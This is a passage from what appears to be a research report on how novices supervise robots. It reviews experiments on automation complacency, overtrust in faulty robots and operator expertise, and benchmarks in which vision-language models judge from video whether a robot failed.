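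Bagheri and Jamieson used the flight task and eye-tracking in *The Impact of Context-Related Reliability on Automation Failure Detection and Scanning Behaviour* (2004). Participants who were told how the automation's reliability depended on circumstances detected more failures, without doing noticeably worse at their other tasks. A care worker who knew that the patrol robot tends to lose its position in corridors with identical doors might learn when to check on it. Most novices don't know this, so they have to spread their attention over the robot's whole round.

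*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports an experiment in which 96 participants monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Participants looked at all three about equally, and their detection of failures changed little with reliability. The paper concludes that people who monitor several automated displays start by trusting the system as a whole. If that holds for robots, a remote operator with one unreliable machine in a fleet of good ones will give the unreliable one too little attention.

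The same participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm attracts attention, but to catch a miss the operator has to notice that nothing has happened. Participants also detected fewer failures in total when their workload was high.

The effect of reliability on failure detection remains unsettled. Merritt and colleagues cite another experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. This evidence is not enough to assume that the automation conundrum holds, at least at the rather low levels of reliability that researchers usually test.

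#### Wandering minds

If trust in a reliable machine frees attention for unrelated thoughts, people's minds should wander more when the machine is more reliable. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested this with 16 employees of a French aerospace laboratory who were new to the task. Each supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. The autopilot chose the wrong side in five of 67 encounters on one day and in 27 of 67 on another. About every two minutes, participants answered a question about what they had just been thinking.

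Participants trusted the better autopilot more, rating it 3.82 out of five on average against 2.93 for the other, but their minds did not wander significantly more when they supervised it. Mind wandering did increase over time, with thoughts unrelated to the task rising from about 30% of answers in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. When their minds wandered, participants had smaller pupils and felt that the task demanded less of them.

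This complicates the trust explanation, because reliability changed trust but not mind wandering. It fits the vigilance decrement better, since the operator's attention fades however the machine behaves. It also fits the 1993 finding that reliability has no effect on people whose only task is monitoring. These participants had no fuel to manage, and an orange circle marked an obstacle when the drone came too close. They caught 87% of the bad autopilot's errors and 92% of the good one's. (The paper's text swaps the two labels, but only the bad autopilot made enough errors for the figures to fit.) With 16 people, the study could have missed a modest effect of reliability on mind wandering, and Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency may take longer than a single session to develop.

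#### Can a questionnaire find the complacent operator?

In 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a questionnaire intended to identify people who are more prone to complacency than others. An employer might want to identify such people before assigning them to supervise robots. The questionnaire asks about attitudes to everyday automation, such as whether the respondent feels safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Several later studies found that scores were related to task performance and error detection.

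The questionnaire originally grouped its items into four factors (confidence, reliance, trust and safety), based on answers from 139 people. Merritt and colleagues gave the 12 published items to 475 online workers and found that neither the four factors nor a single overall score fitted the answers well. Some items were also dated, referring to video recorders and card catalogues.

Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new questionnaire items about what people do when they are busy. The answers formed two scales, one about using automation to reduce workload and one about monitoring it. People who agreed that constantly monitoring automation is a waste of time said they would check a self-driving car or an aircraft's autopilot less often. The correlation was −0.38, so the monitoring scale accounted for about 14% of the variation in how often people expected to check. Scores on the old questionnaire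 were almost unrelated to how often people expected to check.

The questionnaire is still far from ready for use as a selection test. The study found that people's answers to one set of statements about checking predicted their answers to another, but nobody had to detect a failure. Other research also leaves the link between attitude and behaviour uncertain. Merritt and colleagues cite a study in which people who trusted a system more monitored it less effectively, but in a US Army experiment, trust did not predict how much people relied on automation. An employer who excluded applicants with high scores could turn away good operators, and the job would remain just as distracting.

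### Simulated cars

Driving simulators come closer to the task of supervising a moving machine that can do harm. In the late 1990s, Dutch researchers had 20 people ride in a simulated car on an automated highway, where the system controlled their speed and distance from the car in front. When the system failed, the driver had to take over to keep the gap from shrinking to ten centimetres. Only half did. Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment found the same proportion, but the match is weak evidence because, with 20 people, the true share could plausibly be anything from about a quarter to three quarters. The researchers concluded that if drivers have to step in, they should not have a passive role and the failure should be obvious.

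Sixty licensed drivers, most of them students, did a more tedious task in a simulator at Texas Tech University. For 40 minutes, their car steered itself along a straight road in fog at 60 miles per hour. It passed a vehicle waiting at an intersection every two or four seconds, and about one in 19 of these vehicles stuck out into the lane by 38 centimetres. The automation could not detect the ones that stuck out, so the drivers had to press a button whenever they saw one.

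Drivers monitoring automation caught fewer of the dangerous vehicles after the first ten minutes, and their false alarms also fell. A signal detection analysis found that they had become less willing to call a vehicle dangerous (a stricter criterion) and less able to tell dangerous vehicles from safe ones (a loss of sensitivity). Practice might explain the stricter criterion, since dangerous vehicles were almost twice as common in the practice drive, but not the loss of sensitivity. Drivers also detected fewer dangerous vehicles when traffic came faster or when they couldn't predict which side of the road it would appear on.

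Each vehicle was visible for about a third of a second, and sensitivity tends to fall in tasks this demanding. Someone watching a humanoid robot load a dishwasher usually has much longer to see what is going wrong, so these results apply more to brief hazards on the road than to supervision at home. The drivers also never had to steer or brake, so the experiment did not test how well they would have handled the car after noticing a hazard.

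Research on partly automated driving is less consistent overall than these two experiments suggest. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some earlier studies found partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found a workload similar to that of manual driving. Some studies also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on, but others did not.

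### Taking over after the automation fails

An operator who notices the failure still has to take over. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to give advice or make decisions, and then let the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively to passively processing information.

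Brief periods of automation may do no such harm. In a separate experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three flight tasks for ten minutes, then returned it to the participant, and repeated this cycle four times. Performance after the task was returned was not significantly worse than before. This result is compatible with Endsley and Kiris's, because the participants knew when they would get the task back and did not have to recover from a failure. It suggests that regular turns at manual control keep people ready to take over. A care worker who walked every fourth round would also remember better what a complete patrol involves.

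How much the machine does also matters. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combines data from 18 experiments to compare degrees of automation. At a low degree, the machine gathers or analyses information and a person decides what to do. At a higher degree, it recommends or chooses an action, and at a still higher degree, it also carries the action out. The degree also rises when the machine does more of the work at any one of these stages.

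As the degree of automation rose, people performed better and had a lower workload during normal operation, but they tended to perform worse when the automation failed, and they had poorer situation awareness. This harm was most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to selecting actions. On the night patrol, a robot that sends the care worker a picture of each bed to judge is therefore less likely to cause it than one that judges the pictures itself and reports only "patrol complete". A care worker with twelve residents to look after will understandably prefer the second robot.

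Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways, so designers should build their knowledge from complex settings. If they are right, the boundary is a hypothesis to test in a care home rather than a design rule. It is still useful for deciding which function of the robot to vary first.

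### From a half-hour session to a night shift

Even the more reliable automation in the flight task failed twice every ten minutes. At that rate, a care worker would face 96 failures in an eight-hour shift. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance even if reliability were 99% or higher, but they were extrapolating from an experiment in which the level of reliability made no clear difference. Experiments with a single failure are more realistic but produce only one yes-or-no result per person. Researchers would need about 130 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between detection rates of 33% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level.

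Short sessions can reveal some effects. The effect of constant reliability appeared within about 20 minutes, and detection in the foggy drive fell after ten. But half an hour with a new machine can't show whether operators grow more complacent over months of uneventful shifts or learn when their particular robot needs watching.

Volunteers also know that they are taking part in an experiment. Thackray and Touchstone's students had been told that the aid would probably miss something, and a researcher watched them on closed-circuit television. In the researchers' experience, students take such tasks seriously and often seem to see themselves as real controllers. Few care workers on a night shift will be as attentive to a robot that has worked properly all year, but they usually have more than ten seconds to catch a fault. The percentages from these experiments could therefore be too high or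 too low for real supervision, although the comparisons between conditions might still apply.

Student samples are useful here because the participants, like the supervisors this report is about, were novices, in their case at flying and air traffic control. But their inexperience hardly mattered, because the researchers had taught them exactly what a failure looked like. A pointer away from the centre always meant a malfunction, never a deliberate change in how the engine was run. The experiments therefore mostly test whether people look and notice, and leave out recognising and diagnosing faults, which novices should find hardest.

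In recent research on software agents, which write code with little human help, participants have to recognize faults themselves. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found that 36 programmers fixed 28 of 71 defects that the automatic checks did not reveal, and were highly confident in 79% of the cases they got wrong. Beginners fixed 16.7% of these defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, but the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

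## Experiments with novices supervising robots

Robot supervisors, unlike most participants in the laboratory experiments, have to judge for themselves whether a robot is failing, whether it will recover on its own and how to help. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compares how novices and more experienced people make these judgements. Honig and Oron-Gilad's review showed that such comparisons are rare.

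### A stuck robot in a tunnel

The participants were 27 staff and PhD students from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Monash University. Each supervised a simulated tracked robot that explored unknown tunnels and had to cover as much ground as possible before time ran out. They saw views from the robot's cameras, a panel of status information and a 3D map that grew as the robot moved. To intervene, they placed a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to.

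Participants all watched the same four prerecorded missions and could intervene once in each by setting a waypoint for the robot. The mission then ended, and the researchers later ran the simulation forward to find out what the waypoint would have achieved. In three missions the robot eventually got stuck, once in a narrow tunnel, once at a dead end and once near an obstacle on difficult ground. In the other, it kept moving but, late in the run, took a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter new one.

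Jiang and colleagues grouped the participants by the experience they reported. Eleven were novices, with little or no experience of AI, robotics or similar simulations. Another eleven were intermediates, who knew something about AI and robotics but had never used this simulator. The remaining five had substantial experience.

The novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to obvious cues, such as the robot stopping, coming close to a wall or returning to a place it had already visited. The intermediates and experts tended to wait until closer to the researchers' reference point, ten seconds after the robot got stuck. One intermediate waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was up against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Waiting is an easy way to find out whether a robot needs help, but only someone who knows that the robot may free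 itself has a reason to wait.

The novices also placed worse waypoints. Experts directed the robot away from the trouble spot, while novices and intermediates often pointed it in an unhelpful direction and caused detours. In the narrow-tunnel mission, both groups sent the robot into the tunnel without recognising the danger. Overall, the robot covered more ground after help from experts or intermediates than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference (p = 0.13), and some of their interventions worsened the result.

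Only a few participants at any level caught the wasteful route, and in that mission the robot did better alone than with human help. The failure resembles a patrol robot skipping a corridor, since both robots drive normally but in the wrong place. The number of people who caught it is not a fair measure of how well participants could detect it, because the wrong turn came near the end, and anyone who had already raised a false alarm by intervening never saw it.

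The novices quickly noticed that the robot had stopped, but they struggled to judge whether it needed help and to choose help that worked. A study that counted only missed failures would have overlooked most of what went wrong for them. A care worker could make the same errors with a patrol robot that pauses to let a trolley pass. If the worker takes the pause for a fault and sends the robot somewhere else, the residents at the end of the corridor go unchecked.

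The novices did not seem to know how little they had helped. They rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for the experts and 4.2 for the intermediates. An employer who chose supervisors by confidence would therefore pass over the intermediates, whose help was useful. Knowing something about robots may make people aware that a pause can have many explanations. However, only 19 of the 27 participants, including seven novices, gave a rating.

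### How much the tunnel study can support

With only five experts, one or two unusual people could change the group's result. The statistical analysis also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Judging by the degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information the data contain, Jiang and colleagues treated all 108 missions as independent, although each person contributed four. Someone who intervenes early in one mission may well do so in the next. By a rough calculation, if each person's timings correlated at only about 0.2, the p-value for the effect of expertise on timing would rise from 0.006 to about 0.05.

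The comparison with the unaided robot is even weaker. Its degrees of freedom are consistent with one robot run per mission, and four runs in all are too few to establish that novices' help was useless. Jiang and colleagues also report that experts and intermediates beat both the novices and the robot with p-values below 0.001, while the overall test across the four groups gave p = 0.036. If both tests used the same data, that overall result is incompatible with such a clear difference between any two groups. The direction of these differences is therefore more credible than their reported strength.

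Every mission contained a failure, so the study can't provide a false-alarm rate in the usual sense. An intervention before the reference point wasn't necessarily wrong, because the robot had delays earlier in the missions and good help then could have saved time. The design may also have encouraged people to act early, since they knew that they had one intervention to use and that the researchers were interested in it. But eagerness to intervene doesn't explain why the novices' waypoints were worse.

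Timing also depended on differences between individuals other than expertise, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation once the effect of the mission is set aside. The novices worked or studied at research institutions and were probably more at ease with simulated maps than many warehouse or care workers would be. However, a warehouse worker supervising a robot in a familiar building knows the place, an advantage nobody in the tunnel study had.

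The intermediates had never used the simulator, yet the robot covered more ground with their help than without it. This may be the most encouraging finding for training supervisors, because it suggests that general knowledge of robots may help even people who haven't learned the particular machine. However, people who choose to work in robotics may differ from others in ways besides this knowledge, and the study can't separate the effects.

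Almost all participants were willing to help if the robot asked, and most preferred it to ask. This preference did not differ significantly with expertise. A robot could ask for help when its software detects that its wheels are turning without moving it forward. It would not have asked about the wasteful route, because its software had chosen that route.

### When novices press stop, and when they believe the robot

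Jiang and colleagues cite Lewis, Tastan and Sukthankar (2013), *An Adjustable Autonomy Paradigm For Adapting To Expert-Novice Differences*, in support of their results. According to Jiang and colleagues, novices in that study issued stop commands more often and experts exercised more decisive control. But the task was different, because participants were steering several robots that had to carry objects together without dropping them. Stopping is sensible for a person who is still learning to steer, so frequent stops while steering are weak evidence that novices will interrupt a robot driving itself.

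Lewis and colleagues adjusted the robots' autonomy to the operator's skill. Milliken and Hollinger's results support this approach, since extra autonomy helped low-skill users avoid obstacles more than it helped high-skill users. But someone who steers badly then has to supervise a more autonomous robot and judge when it is failing. Jiang's novices found that judgement difficult too.

A robot can also help its supervisor by displaying how likely it is to succeed. According to Jiang and colleagues, novices in *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) ignored this information. Conlon and colleagues themselves, however, write that the robot's reports helped operators understand when they could rely on it, and that performance improved.

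*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) reports a related experiment by the same three researchers, who found nearly the opposite of ignoring. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid. Debris could throw the robot off course, and a crater ended the task. Participants could abort, and they could switch between letting the robot drive and steering it themselves at any time.

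Before some tasks, a message above the map rated the robot's confidence on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". The software calculated this rating for one group by simulating the task 100 times, and picked it at random for another. Participants took more control when the rating was poor and left more to the robot when the rating was good. They tended to do so whether or not the rating was accurate.

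Accurate ratings reduced the number of tasks that ended in a crater, compared with showing no rating. Part of the reduction may have come from people giving up, because they aborted tasks more often when ratings were present. The payment scheme deducted five points for a failure and three for an abort, so aborting was better than letting the robot drive if its chance of failure was above 60%. It also deducted three points for thirty manual moves, which gave people a reason to trust the automatic mode when they could.

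Conlon and colleagues did not compare novices with experts, so their experiment can't show that lack of training made people follow random ratings. It does show that a confidence message is only useful if the robot's software can assess the robot well. The message was also a forecast made before the task began, and Conlon and colleagues warn that such a forecast can go out of date during a long or complex task. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, the robot reassesses its competence during the task.

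### Failures that pass for successes

A robot's movements can mislead an onlooker, much as a message can. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, using online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in a bin. Each of the 326 participants watched three videos. Before each one, they bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from one to five. The researchers scored perceived reliability from −5 to +5, counting confidence in the robot as positive and confidence in the coin as negative.

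The first video showed a success, a failure, or a failure followed by a success. Violette and colleagues named the failures after categories of human error. In the slip, the gripper didn't open and pushed the bottle along. In the lapse, the arm reached towards the bottle and froze for 15 seconds. In the mistakes, the arm moved smoothly but handled the wrong object, putting a reusable thermos or a stapler in the bin, or a marker pen in a mug.

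| Failure in the first video | Average change in perceived reliability |
|---|---|
| Slip: pushes the bottle | −3.40 |
| Lapse: freezes | −2.46 |
| Mistake: puts a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Mistake: puts a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Mistake: puts a thermos in the bin | +0.19 |

Novices gave the robot less credit when it moved clumsily than when it smoothly performed the wrong task. The evidence for a difference between the failures is fairly weak, because each average has a standard error of more than 0.8 and the overall test just missed significance after a correction for multiple tests. The ranking also doesn't reflect how much harm each failure could do. A bottle left on the table can go in the bin later, but a thermos thrown away by mistake may be hard to recover once the rubbish has been collected.

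When Violette and colleagues asked viewers whether the robot had moved the water bottle into the bin, 42% of those who saw the thermos mistake said yes, even though the bottle was still on the table. That is only about 11 people, but the error matters because a supervisor who makes it has no reason to intervene. People do not need training in robotics to tell a thermos from a disposable bottle. Attention to the goal of the task helps, so a cleaner who knows which objects people want to keep might do better here than an engineer who is watching the gripper.

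Other viewers recognised a mistake but still judged the robot generously. One reasoned that the robot was capable because it had moved the stapler well, though it might not pick up the right item. This is a fair assessment of the arm's grip, but choosing the right item matters more for a household robot that sorts medicines from sweets.

Trust also came back quickly. After two successful videos, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least three out of five, although those who had seen a failure without a recovery remained slightly less confident than the rest. Two successes are weak evidence, because a robot that works only half the time will succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (Bruder and Welch, 2024), people who watched a simulated arm in virtual reality had trouble both perceiving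 and understanding changes in its reliability.

The viewers in the betting study could not stop the robot, and the study did not compare them with roboticists. The results therefore concern what people conclude from a failure, and do not show how much training would change those conclusions.

### Following a robot that has just failed

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on trust in a faulty robot. A robot steered by a hidden researcher led each participant to a meeting room. For some participants, it went into the wrong room on the way and drove in a circle twice. While the participant filled in a survey behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. Outside the door, the robot, now brightly lit, pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked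 doorway through which the participant had come in.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it perform badly. Although 13 is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would follow a robot after seeing it fail runs from 75% to 100%.

However, following the robot was not obviously the wrong decision, because there was an exit where it pointed and the participants did not know that the doorway they had used was safe. Smaller variations of the experiment provide better evidence of overtrust. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, by Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, reports that an experimenter told several participants that the robot had broken down, and that people questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room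 blocked by furniture. Most people who saw it point to a dark room did not leave the way they had entered.

These people were evacuees, not operators. They had no stop button, and nobody had asked them to check the robot. But like supervisors, they had to decide whether to accept a machine's output or look for another source of information. The marked exit was that other source, as walking down the corridor to check the last room would be for a supervisor.

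The same laboratory had found the opposite in simulations. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) reports a significant loss of trust after a robot guide failed once. According to *The Development of Overtrust*, people in the earlier virtual tests did not follow the faulty robot. That paper suggests that real danger may encourage people to hand over responsibility. The researchers themselves suspected that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. The virtual and physical experiments differed in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

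No independent team appears to have repeated the smoke experiment. The group's follow-up, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), describes physical evacuation experiments as daunting to run and uses virtual reality instead, though it aims to make the threat feel more real. It also notes that the earlier work left many factors unexplored. Until someone repeats the physical experiment with other robots and buildings, the finding that everybody followed the robot is best treated as a warning of what can happen under pressure, not as an estimate of how often it happens.

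Ordinary supervision gives people more time to change their minds than an evacuation does. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), participants could switch between levels of autonomy while working with a robot whose reliability dropped at different points in a run. The drops affected their trust, how often and when they switched, and how well they thought they had performed. Unlike the evacuees, they did respond to a failing robot, but their trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. If this holds generally, an operator who feels in command may trust a robot more than its record justifies.

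The timing of trust measurements also matters, because a single score at the end of a shift can't fully capture how a robot's failures affected trust. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) points out that a questionnaire after the run conceals how trust rose and fell, and that the first and last events can influence the answers too much. Earlier work had suggested that the timing of a drop in reliability affects both trust and how people divide control with the robot. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) found that when a robot fails repeatedly, people's view of it depends on the type and order of the failures and on whether the robot shows awareness of them.

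### How one poor mental model can cause both errors

The same novice can trust a robot too much at one moment and intervene too early at another. A general excess or lack of trust would not explain both errors. People also differ in what they take as evidence of a failure, and a novice with a poor mental model of the robot can overreact to one sign and disregard another.

Suppose, for example, that a tunnel robot is failing 10% of the times its operator, a novice, looks at it. It pauses to recalculate its route 80% of the times it is failing, but also 40% of the times it is working. The novice thinks a working robot hardly ever pauses. The robot also sometimes drives steadily through a tunnel it has already explored, and it does this much more often when it is failing. The novice doesn't keep track of which tunnels have been explored, so they notice only the steady driving and take it as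 a good sign.

If a is the share of failing occasions on which a sign appears and b the share of working ones, the chance that a robot showing the sign is failing is

P = 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9b)

| What the robot does | True a and b | True chance of failure | Novice's a and b | Novice's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 80%, 40% | 18% | 80%, 5% | 64% |
| Drives steadily through an explored tunnel | 50%, 5% | 53% | 20%, 90% | 2% |

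The novice intervenes when the robot pauses, although it is probably fine, and leaves it alone on the wasteful route, although it is more likely than not to be failing. Yet the novice correctly believes that the robot is failing 10% of the time overall, so a warning to trust it less would do little good. If the novice believed that it was failing 30% of the time, their estimate of the chance of failure would rise to 87% for the pause but only to 9% for the steady driving on the wasteful route. They would be even more eager to interrupt a working robot and would still overlook the wasteful route.

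This account fits the early interventions in the tunnels and the smooth mistakes in the videos, and it may partly explain the behaviour in the smoke. Someone who doesn't know why a robot drove in circles can treat it as an isolated glitch, whereas someone who suspects a faulty map would expect the same fault to affect the evacuation. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech that people seem to believe robots know more about the world than they do. But a poor mental model can't explain why people followed a faulty robot through real smoke and not in a simulation, since they presumably knew equally little about robots in both. Fear, time pressure or the robot's apparent authority must have contributed.

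None of these experiments measured mental models directly. Researchers could do so by stopping a recording at several points and asking participants what the robot will do next and why. If the explanation is right, people who predict badly should intervene more often when the robot pauses harmlessly and miss more wasteful routes, whatever their overall trust in the robot. To measure both errors, researchers would need to include recordings of missions in which nothing goes wrong and let missions continue after early interventions.

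Practice alone may not correct a novice's mental model of the robot. An operator who steps in at every pause never learns that the robot would have resumed on its own a few seconds later, and may take its recovery as proof that the help was needed.

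## Benchmark tests: which robot failures can be seen on video

The robots stuck in the tunnels stopped moving, which gave their supervisors a clue. But many newer robots run on a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements, and they may keep moving smoothly after they fail. Researchers have not yet measured how often untrained people notice these failures across a wide range of robots and tasks, but they have measured how often AI models detect them on video, because they hope to automate the checking.

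### Robots without error codes

A programmer who writes a robot's routine by hand divides the job into steps and can add a check to each one. If the gripper should be holding a box but its fingers have closed completely, the program can stop and report a failed grasp. Even a novice can read such a message. But the checks cover only the failures that the programmer thought of. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) note in *Guardian* that early rule-based detectors struggled with tasks whose structure nobody had defined in advance.

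A learned policy has no such list of steps. It repeatedly takes the latest camera images, the robot's position and the instruction, and outputs the next short series of movements. Nothing in that output indicates whether the previous movement worked. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting failures in learned policies, shows two policies missing an object they should have grasped and then moving on to put it down. An engineer watching the robot would get no error code either, so this part of the difficulty comes from the robot and not from the supervisor's lack of training.

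A robot can also move faultlessly but towards the wrong target. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, ran two learned policies on 90 simulated household tasks that were not in their training data. In 72% of the instructions it failed, each policy misread a phrase such as "the middle bowl" or picked the wrong object, for instance a can instead of the milk. In under a quarter, the robot reached the right target but moved too far, not far enough or with the wrong force. In the remaining few, it finished the first part of the task and abandoned the second.

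One annotator did all this labelling, and the proportions could be quite different for familiar instructions. Still, an onlooker who doesn't know which bowl the robot was asked to fetch will see only competent movement. The viewers who watched a robot arm throw away a thermos had the same problem, even though they had been told the task.

### A peg three millimetres short

Suppose a robot has to push a peg 20 millimetres into a hole but stops at 17, releases the peg and starts its next task. If a 640-pixel-wide image covers a metre of table, each pixel spans about 1.6 millimetres, so the 3-millimetre error is at most about two pixels high. From directly above, it may not be visible at all. By comparison, an apple eight centimetres across that lands beside its bowl covers about 2,000 pixels.

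Someone standing at the table could bend down to look at the peg, or wiggle it. A remote operator has only the video, unless the screen also shows readings from a force sensor on the robot.

### What FailBench found

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) contains 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. Of the attempts, 1,176 were failures, and about three quarters of these happened naturally rather than being staged or created by editing. The researchers tested 13 vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. Each model received the instruction and a recording of the attempt, and had to judge whether the robot had succeeded.

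The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes judged correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary accuracy can make a useless detector look good when most attempts are failures. For a model called RoboFAC-7B, its developers reported an accuracy of about 81% on a test in which calling every attempt a failure would have scored 80%. On a separate set of 60 clips, the model classed all 30 failures as failures, but also 28 of the 30 successes, which gave it a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

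The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, so it misjudged roughly one attempt in four. Five of the models had been trained to detect robot failures, and all five scored below the general-purpose models they were built from, though the difference was negligible for two of them.

The models did worst on assembly, in which robots fitted parts together on a task board. No model scored above 0.60 in the main test, and the average was 0.52. With only 124 assembly clips, a score of 0.60 has a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.69, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. Scores were far higher on some other sets. One model reached 0.95 on staged grasping and positioning errors, and Gemini reached 0.89 on moving items between bins, where most failures occurred because the robot ran out of time.

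Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that models do well when the outcome depends on how an object moves, but score close to chance when it depends on physical contact. The assembly scores fit this, but the general rule is less certain because it comes partly from reading a small share of the errors without a fixed protocol, and nobody has labelled all the clips by the kind of evidence they contain.

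A later test suggests that the size of the visible difference between success and failure may matter more than whether the parts touch. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) included 80 attempts at putting a ring on a peg or unclipping a cable, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged 77 of them correctly from four frames each. Both tasks involve contact, but a colourful ring that has missed its peg is easy to see.

In another FailBench experiment, a model first drew a box around the part of the picture that would settle the outcome, then judged only what was inside the box. This raised Gemini's score from 0.77 to 0.80, correcting 223 wrong judgements but making 160 correct ones wrong. Here too, the full picture had contained at least some evidence that the model failed to use.

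#### When the picture is ambiguous

Gemma-4-31B-it, one of the stronger models, writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the errors that the researchers read, this reasoning often included the right doubt, but the model still judged the attempt a success. In one case, a toy was at the mouth of a drawer, and the model passed the attempt without resolving the question in its reasoning of whether the toy was actually inside. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the apple appeared in no later frame, but the model's reasoning described it as clearly visible in the bowl.

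More cameras did not always help. When a robot reached for grapes, one view made them appear to be between its jaws, while two others showed them still on the table. The model had all three views but judged the attempt a success. Wrong answers also came with longer reasoning than right ones, averaging about 1,870 characters compared with about 1,460, perhaps because harder clips prompted more reasoning.

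A model can also lean towards reporting failure. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on a system that generates robot videos, compares GPT-5's judgements with human labels on 100 clips of real robots. GPT-5 recognised 45 of the 50 failures but only about 33 of the 50 successes. The direction of the bias apparently depends on the model, its instructions or the clips, so a care home could not assume that its detector would raise false alarms rather than miss failures.

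#### Newer models

FailBench did not include the latest models, but Chen tested several of them in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached a balanced accuracy of 93% on 268 attempts by one type of low-cost robot arm, but only 78% on 459 attempts from eight other combinations of laboratory, robot and camera. GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost the same, with 93% and 79%.

Chen's own detector, which was trained on other recordings of the low-cost arm, scored 95% on that arm and 78% elsewhere, slightly below the 79% that the model it was built from scored elsewhere. A high score in one laboratory is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work in another, and even weaker evidence that it will work in a home. However, the OpenAI models received only four frames per attempt and might do better with more.

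### Would people do better?

FailBench has no human baseline, so its scores are only indirect evidence of what people would miss. The closest human evidence comes from Chen's test, for which one person labelled 200 videos that robot owners and researchers had shared online and found the outcome unclear in 65. If that person is typical, a remote operator watching attentively would still be unsure about a third of such clips.

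In *RoboGaze* (2026), two people trained in robotics judged whether AI-generated video clips contained a robot failure. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If half the clips had contained a failure, they would have agreed on about 87% of the clips. However, failures in AI-generated videos may not resemble those of real robots, and the two people could both have been wrong about some clips on which they agreed.

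A person and a model may well fail on different clips. A householder knows from experience how a badly stacked plate looks just before it slides, and can walk round the table for another view, but unlike a model can get bored after hundreds of plates. Both should do badly only when the video doesn't show the evidence, as with the peg seen from above. To compare them fairly, researchers would need to show the FailBench clips to novices and roboticists, and let some of them see the robot in person.

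FailBench also leaves out much of what robot supervisors have to watch. It covers only tabletop attempts by arms with two-fingered grippers, and it excludes planning failures. It has no humanoids or patrol robots, so it would not include a case like the skipped room on the night patrol.

### Detectors that read the robot's own signals

Some detectors read signals from the policy while the robot works, instead of judging a video. This requires access to the policy's inner workings, so a householder could not simply buy one and attach it. Three of these detectors measure quite different things.

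The detector in *SAFE* uses the numbers that the robot's network computes before it chooses a movement. These numbers tend to look alike when a robot is failing, even in different tasks. A small second network, trained on successful and failed runs, converts these numbers into a failure score. On simulated tasks that were not in its training data, it gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time.

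*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, a method that needs no examples of failure. It learns what the robot's camera images and positions look like in successful runs, and scores how unusual the current ones are. Some versions also use the planned movements. The best versions averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots.

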